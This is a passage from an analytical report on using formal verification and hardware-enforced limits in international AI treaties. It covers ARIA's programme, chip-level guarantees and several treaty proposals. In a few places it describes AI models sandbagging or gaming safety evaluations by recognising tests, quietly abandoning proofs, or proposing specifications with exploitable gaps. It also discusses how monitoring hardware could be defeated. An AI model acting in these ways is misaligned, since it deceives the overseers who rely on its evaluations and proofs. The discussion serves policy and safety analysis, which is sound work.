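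ARIA's model also assumes that the players agree on the risks. If State A instead thinks that mainstream AI has a 50% accident risk and State B thinks it has a 10% risk, State B will choose mainstream AI whatever State A does. If State A knows this, it expects a payoff of 0.25 from safe design and 0.38 from mainstream AI, so it will join the race even though it thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe.

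Sharing evidence about the risks is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult even for organisations that cooperate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Rival governments would have less access and more reason to distrust each other's conclusions.

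The model's assumption that safe design has only a 5% chance of winning a race is pessimistic about GS AI. In the illustrative game with a 50% accident risk, if safe design could win more than about a third of races, it would be the better choice whatever the other player did, so neither state would need to trust the other. At a 20% risk, however, players would still be tempted to choose mainstream AI even if safe design won most races, partly because a mainstream player who loses to a safe winner still gets a nearly equal share.

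### What the safety tax consists of

In ARIA's model the safety tax is a single number, but it would burden a developer in several ways. Someone has to write the specification and the world model and find the proof. The finished system may reach users later, do fewer things, or run more slowly, as programs compiled with CompCert do.

Dalrymple and colleagues focus mainly on development costs, which they expect developers to spread over many systems. Suppose, for illustration, that a specification, a world model and proof tools for a power grid cost £50 million, and that verifying each controller then costs £1 million. If thorough testing costs £6 million per controller, the two methods cost the same after ten controllers. After fifty, verification has cost £100 million in total and testing £300 million.

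This saving is realistic only if later controllers can use the same specification and world model. Successive controllers for one grid probably could, with updates whenever the grid changed. The saving is less likely for general-purpose models, because people may find new uses for each new version and the world model would have to cover them all. Developers would still do some testing to look for errors in the world model.

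The delay from certification may put a frontier system at a greater disadvantage than the work itself. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) measure progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

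At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If certification took six months, frontier models could handle tasks about three times as long by the time the certified system was in use. Most of the tasks involve software, and the models are weaker, though improving, at work that depends on judgement. The trend may also slow. Even so, a government comparing its certified system with a rival's newest model would have good reason to worry about a six-month delay.

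The delay matters much less for a grid controller, because a controller that keeps the power on remains useful even when a newer model can write longer programs.

### Where a certificate could improve performance

In some industries, companies may not use AI at all unless it is certified. Dalrymple looked for applications where companies hesitated to automate because they could not rely on existing systems. In these applications, a certified controller would compete with current methods, such as older software and human planners, and could be worth more than the cost of its proof.

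Grid operators, for instance, keep spare power stations ready in case demand rises or a line fails. Suppose an operator keeps 10% of its capacity in reserve because it does not know how badly a controller might perform. If a certificate shows that 7% is enough to meet the limit on blackouts, the operator can stop paying for the other 3%. A medicine supplier could similarly hold less stock if it had a proven limit on the risk of shortages.

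Dalrymple set out to test this idea in simulation. He wanted his programme to train a controller with proven safety limits that also outperformed uncertified controllers and coped better with unexpected events. He then wanted an organisation to adopt a certified system for everyday use in a field where automation could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

Success would have been strong evidence that a controller can be certified without performing worse. But it would have shown little about the advantages that governments fear losing, such as faster weapons research or better intelligence analysis. No certified system does that work, so a treaty that allowed only certified systems would have to exempt it or require governments to do it without AI.

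### The charge of uncompetitiveness

Hatfield-Dodds considers competitiveness a serious weakness of guaranteed-safe designs. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI that writes verified software, but calls it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports using explicit programs wherever they outperform machine learning, but thinks they are unlikely to do so at the tasks machine learning does best. People will still want machine learning systems for those tasks, and someone will have to manage the risks.

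The objection is strongest against Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to replace most neural networks with verified programs. A gatekeeper design keeps the neural network and restricts what it can do, so it may lose much less performance. It can also use each new frontier model on release, if the verifier checks the model's plans rather than the model itself. But the gatekeeper would have to refuse or switch to its backup in situations the world model doesn't cover, while an uncertified system with the same frontier model could still act. This should be rare on a well-understood grid but would happen with most requests to a general assistant.

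Hatfield-Dodds also argues that restricting AI to tools would not last, because someone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry it out. This is a good argument against certificates that cover only single answers, since a series of individually harmless actions can lead to a harmful result. A certificate for a whole controller can cover the loop, as the fault counter's certificate does for runs of any length. But it covers only loops that the world model describes, and the person with the robot may be using the tool in a setting that the model does not describe.

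The charge therefore seems right for general-purpose AI but unproven for controllers. Neither side had a direct comparison of certified and uncertified systems, and the programme that might have produced one changed direction.

### ARIA's change of course

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the programme's machine-learning track, which was meant to build the AI parts of the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive "by default".

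ARIA made the decision quickly. Applications were about to close when Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped at once, and the chief executive agreed to stop. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the track into tools for writing models and checking proofs.

ARIA then dropped its planned call for applications to physical systems, such as power grids. The original aim was to demonstrate a safer way for companies to offer powerful AI. Customers would use AI through a gatekeeper for a particular task, instead of through a chatbot that answers anyone about anything. This depended on companies keeping the most dangerous models away from the public. According to ARIA's programme page, the pace of frontier AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become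 openly available. ARIA considered extending a few existing projects.

Dalrymple later became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann's May 2026 plan focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, partly because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

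ARIA stopped before testing a certified controller against an uncertified one, so these changes were not a response to a loss, and the 16.9% in its model is as uncertain as it was in 2024. The machine-learning decision is mildly encouraging for GS AI, because Dalrymple thought ordinary commercial progress would accomplish that work without him.

The other decisions are more discouraging for a treaty. In the model, states hold back for ten years while they make the world safe. Dalrymple turned to cybersecurity because AI might change society sooner than he had thought, so the programme needed results sooner. The formula spreads AI's value evenly over time, which leaves out the possibility that an early lead could determine who gets the later value. If a few years are enough for a rival to gain a decisive lead, a government will find ten years of restraint much harder to accept than the formula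 implies.

### Competing with models that anyone can download

The model also has only two players, whereas many companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how long these models took to match earlier scores by the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

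Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different combination of tests and finds an average lag of about four months since January 2026. The difference in scores is about the size of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Test scores may not capture everything that makes a model useful, but the two estimates are close enough to suggest a lag of months.

If State A and State B used only certified systems, they would have to compete with everyone who had downloaded an uncertified model. A third state could use such a model for research that the treaty barred the other two from doing. A company could move its work abroad. Copies already on people's computers would keep working whatever the two governments agreed.

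These users would still need chips, which limits how much they could do. A certified system with enough computing power might also do better at a narrow task than a general model on a small computer. But the two states could no longer rely on each other's promises for protection from uncertified AI. They would need defences against it from the start, which supports ARIA's decision to work on cybersecurity.

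### Do stronger general models make proofs cheaper?

Frontier progress could also help certified systems catch up, because AI can now write proofs that used to take specialists years. Dalrymple expects progress on frontier systems and progress on certified systems to reinforce each other. AI companies want difficult tasks to train their models on, and ARIA's open-source tools could supply them. A model can pass software tests by exploiting gaps in them, but it is harder to cheat on a proof, which has to cover every case. Models trained on such tasks would then be better at using the tools.

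However, the same progress makes uncertified work cheaper. Suppose a program costs £100 to write and £900 to prove correct. If AI makes both jobs ten times cheaper, the verified program still costs ten times as much as the unverified one. The extra cost falls from £900 to £90, which many more customers would pay. But a state with a fixed budget could still produce ten times as much unverified software as verified. To reduce that ratio, the cost of proof has to fall faster than the cost of writing the program.

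Ammann thinks verification has so far been falling behind. To show how fast AI now produces software, Ammann's plan cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs without human help, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Tools that let many AI agents search for proofs at once are meant to help verification catch up.

Some parts of certification may hardly speed up at all. For a treaty, auditing the world model could easily become the slowest step. If finding a proof takes six months and the audit by both states' experts takes another six, instant proofs would still leave a six-month delay. AI could help the auditors, but State B would be reluctant to rely on State A's models, and both governments would still have to negotiate.

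Relying on general models also makes the approach less safe. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a specialised AI that would know only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker. With so little knowledge of the world, it would have few ways to seek power. General frontier models' knowledge of grids, factories and people makes them better suited to writing world models, but also more dangerous. Ammann lists as an open question whether such models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A checker would reject a false proof from an uncooperative model, but it could not detect that the model had given up on a proof it could have found, or had suggested a specification with a gap it could exploit.

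A treaty that relied on uncertified frontier models to write proofs for certified systems would have to let somebody train and run those models. State A might keep one in a sealed data centre and use it only for proofs, but it could put the model to other work whenever it chose to break the seal. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, State A complies only if State B is likely to catch a violation in time to join the race on equal terms. Because State A's model would already be trained and running, State B might have only days to notice and respond.

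## What could a treaty require to be proved, and what do current proposals require?

A treaty could require proofs about monitoring equipment, AI chips, an AI system that does one task, or a general agent, which can pursue many kinds of goals on its own. For example, if State A keeps its frontier model in a sealed data centre, State B will want proof that the seal works. That is a much narrower claim than "the model is safe", and engineers are much closer to proving it.

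| Object of the proof | Who writes the specification | How mature the methods are | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring equipment works as stated | Engineers from both states | Good for software, poor for sensors and tamper detection | The equipment works, but the AI system it watches is unsafe |
| AI chips obey limits on place, time or use | Negotiators and chip designers | Good for small programs; protection against a determined state is still in development | A system causes harm within the limits |
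| A system for one task stays within a risk limit | Experts on the task, and both governments | Promising for small controllers, untested on a full-size grid | The world model leaves out a hazard |
| A general agent is safe | Nobody yet knows how to write it | No adequate method | Any harm that the definition of "safe" omits |

### Equipment that watches

Nuclear inspectors already depend on instruments they leave on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. For AI, it suggests tamper-proof cameras and measurements of a data centre's power use,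 heat and network traffic.

Suppose the two states install a recorder on the network cables of State A's data centre. State B wants it to record all the traffic, and State A wants it to send out nothing except an agreed summary. Both demands are about what a small program does, and researchers have proved similar properties of seL4 and the HACMS quadcopter. This specification should be the easiest of the four to negotiate, because the states don't have to agree on what counts as harm.

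A proof about a camera's software cannot show that the camera is pointing at a real room and not at a screen. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems. They suggest using several sensors and checking that the readings are consistent. For example, a data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so if the power meter shows 5 megawatts while the cooling system's sensors show 10 megawatts of heat being removed, at least one of the instruments is wrong.

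Another of their unsolved problems is to prove that a device will detect every physically possible attack on it. The device might have sensors for temperature, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and delete its secret keys if any sensor detects an intruder. But an attacker could then disable the device just by disturbing it. State A could disable State B's recorder this way and blame an accident. MIRI's draft sensibly covers such cases by requiring a state to switch off its chips if the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how the state is using them. Inspectors or approved equipment must then keep confirming that the chips are off.

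### Chips with built-in limits

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose limits that the chips themselves would enforce. A program could have an expiry date, which the chip would check against a protected clock. A "geofenced" chip would contain a satellite navigation receiver and work only in permitted places. A "throttled" chip would need a steady supply of digital tokens. If the tokens expired quickly, their issuer could shut down every chip that depended on them by stopping the supply.

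Tegmark and Omohundro first heard the token idea from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes a way to locate a chip without satellite navigation. A trusted station sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. Slow cables can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. Inspectors can narrow down the location by using several stations. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because a thief with a copy could answer from somewhere else.

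Aguirre also suggests giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. This would limit the size of a cluster, which matters because training a large model requires very fast connections between many chips.

Rival states would have to decide who issues the tokens. If State A alone could issue them for its own chips, the limit would not restrain it. If both states had to sign each token, State B could shut down State A's AI industry by refusing to sign. Aguirre mentions that a chip could require signatures from a minimum number of authorities. For instance, each state could hold two keys and a neutral body one, with any three keys enough to issue a token. State A would then need either the neutral body or State B to agree, and State B could not block a token by itself. A proof could show that the chip counts the signatures correctly, but the states would still have to trust the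 neutral body.

### A processor that can learn new rules

A treaty's rules may change faster than states can replace their chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a device, FlexHEG, that could be added to AI chips to enforce different rules over time. Its designers include Ammann and Dalrymple, who worked on ARIA's programme.

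*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors how an AI chip is used and checks that this use follows the rules. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The designers want the rules to be updatable and everything to be open source, so that each state can examine it. The rules could limit the computing used for training, control who may run a model, or enforce a safety procedure automatically.

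The second report in the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), gives an example of counting operations across many chips. A single chip cannot enforce a limit on a training run. Suppose a treaty forbids runs of more than 10^24 operations. Ten thousand chips can reach that total in less than three days at a typical speed, but each will have done only 10^20. The guarantee processors therefore have to detect which chips are working together and add up their totals.

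The chip's owner also has to be able to trust the device. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) says the device must not leak the owner's data or interfere with the owner's work. He cites HACMS as evidence that people can write software without exploitable bugs. He divides the question of feasibility into six smaller problems, some of which are still partly unsolved.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, point out that developers could use verification hardware to prove that a model had passed specific safety evaluations without exposing sensitive information. This would be very useful to State B, but it would prove only that the test results are genuine, so a model that behaved well just because it recognised the test would still get a valid certificate.

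### How soon, and how much protection?

Researchers disagree about how close such chips are. Aguirre says the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his plan. Scher and colleagues think current mechanisms probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass them. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop good protection against a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught. They had seen little progress in the year or so since then.

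Both views could be right, because they concern different adversaries. Aguirre's first version relies partly on laws that companies have to obey, and he agrees that robust protection will need new generations of chips. MIRI's draft is designed for governments that may order their own engineers to break the protection, so it keeps inspectors on site until the technology is mature. It also covers existing chips, whose owners could refuse to install an update.

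Proofs about chips could be valuable in a treaty because they cover every program the chips run, including programs nobody can analyse. But they guarantee only that a limit on computing is kept, and that limit can become less useful even while the proof remains correct. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a permitted run of 10^24 operations would train a model as able as one that originally took 2.7 × 10^25. For this reason, their draft also restricts research into better training methods, which no chip can monitor.

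### Systems for one task, and for any task

A treaty that required proofs about single-task systems, such as power grid controllers, would have to define "single-task". Aguirre calls a system narrow if its range of tasks is fixed and quite limited, and its developers designed and trained it specifically for those tasks. A small controller that learned only from grid data would qualify. A controller adapted from a frontier model, as in ARIA's original plan, might not, because it could still have many of that model's other abilities.

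A thief could copy the controller, remove the gatekeeper and use the network for something the certificate does not cover. State B might therefore accept the certificate alone for a small network but also want chip limits for an adapted frontier model.

General agents still lack even a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro leave open which principles, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to modern codes of AI ethics, could be made precise enough to serve as one. Aguirre is more pessimistic about the most powerful systems. He compares a person controlling a superintelligent AI to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's rules required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not follow or direct what the company did. He still hopes researchers might build a very different kind of general intelligence with provable safety properties.

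A more modest aim is to prove one important property of a general agent. Aguirre gives the example of proving that a human can shut it down. This is much easier to specify than "safe" and would be well worth proving. However, the people in charge would still have to notice the danger in time and decide to shut the agent down. The proof would also have to cover any copies the agent had made, or show that it could not make them.

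### What the treaty proposals require

Most proposals for AI treaties concern powerful general systems, for which proofs are least developed. They include MIRI's draft, Aguirre's plan and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Two public statements also set conditions for building advanced AI. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until certain conditions were met. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued the other statement in Venice in 2024.

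| Proposal | What would permit a restricted system | Who decides | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | For medium-sized training runs, approved methods and written permission; for ending the ban, a record of success in alignment research, scientific consensus and strong controls | American and Chinese inspectors for single runs; the treaty's council for changes to the agreement | Not among these conditions |
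| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits of the model, information security and company governance | A network of AI safety institutes, which can pause development | Not among the main requirements |
| Superintelligence statement | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | No body named | Not mentioned |
| Venice statement | A quantitative safety case that would convince scientists | National authorities | A proof could support the case, but other evidence could too |
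| Aguirre's plan | A safety case, with stricter requirements for more powerful systems | National authorities, and an international agency for the highest limits | Named as one possible basis for permission |

MIRI's draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from the United States and China must be present and approve each run in writing, and either side can refuse. Developers may use only methods on an approved list. For runs below 10^22, developers need no permission.

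Under these thresholds, a certificate would make little difference. The largest power-grid planner in the 2026 verification competition had 680,000 parameters. Training it on a billion examples would take about 4 × 10^15 operations, less than one two-millionth of the level at which permission is needed. A frontier model would be over the limit however good its developer's proof was.

The main way around the limit is an exemption, which the treaty's technical body can grant for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, and for others that its Director-General considers safe. A developer could support an application with a proof, but the draft does not require one or treat one as sufficient. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either country could block a system even after its own checker had accepted the certificate.

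*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this decision to more countries. A council of 15 would approve exemptions by a two-thirds majority, so six members could block one. A single hostile government could not block an exemption for a certified system, but either great power might refuse to join a treaty in which the others could outvote it.

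MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but they propose limiting the computing that goes into them because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Other proposals also limit computing, but Scholefield and colleagues found that the suggested thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Chips could enforce any of these thresholds exactly, but the disagreement shows how uncertain researchers are about which one would prevent a disaster.

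Scholefield and colleagues rely on audits, although they recognise that today's tests are limited. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. They also discuss an argument that a model without a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes a test of the ability is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The first half of the argument is less reassuring if a model can recognise the test and deliberately fail it.

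The superintelligence statement, as Scher and colleagues quote it, calls for "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". A proof might help produce that consensus, but the signatories did not ask for one, and other evidence might convince scientists. The Venice statement is closer to GS AI because it calls for a quantitative analysis, as other safety-critical industries do. Such an analysis could combine test results, failure rates and expert judgement without proving anything about the system as a whole.

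### Where Aguirre names proof

Aguirre is the only one of these to name proof as a basis for permission. He would limit training to 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and separately limit how fast a system can run. An international agency could raise these limits if it considered this safe, and he gives "the level of provable safety guarantees" as an example of the standard. His legal plan would also make developers strictly liable for any harm that highly capable, general and autonomous systems cause, unless they showed that a system was provably safe or that a risk analysis found negligible expected harm.

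Even Aguirre's proposal would not always require a developer to provide a proof. Below the limits, he asks for a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is under an authorised level. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it, which leaves room for evidence other than proof. He also wants governments to fund formal verification, starting with features such as an off-switch.

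A rival state would worry about who approves the safety case. Under Aguirre's plan, a system that is strong in two of three qualities (autonomy, generality and intelligence) would need approval from national authorities wherever people can use it. If State A used such a system only at home, State B's regulator would never see the case. A certificate that State B could check itself would be particularly useful in that situation, but the plan does not require State A to share one. Aguirre wants later agreements to harmonise the standards and possibly create international agencies to review the cases.

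### Political positions in late 2026

The main political proposals also rely on other methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require leading AI companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing and host independent evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside evaluators could run tests in that time, but it would probably be too short for two rival governments to audit a new world model unless they had already agreed on most of it.

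Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Under such a ban, a developer might want to prove that a system lacked a forbidden trait, but would first need an exact definition of that trait.

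The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not published anything an engineer could use as a specification. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

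Those words could mean that a person must approve every important action, that a person can switch the system off, or only that a government is responsible for it. An engineer might be able to prove either of the first two for a particular system, though each would need its own specification and proof. The third is a matter of law. Negotiators would have to choose one of these meanings before anyone could begin a proof.
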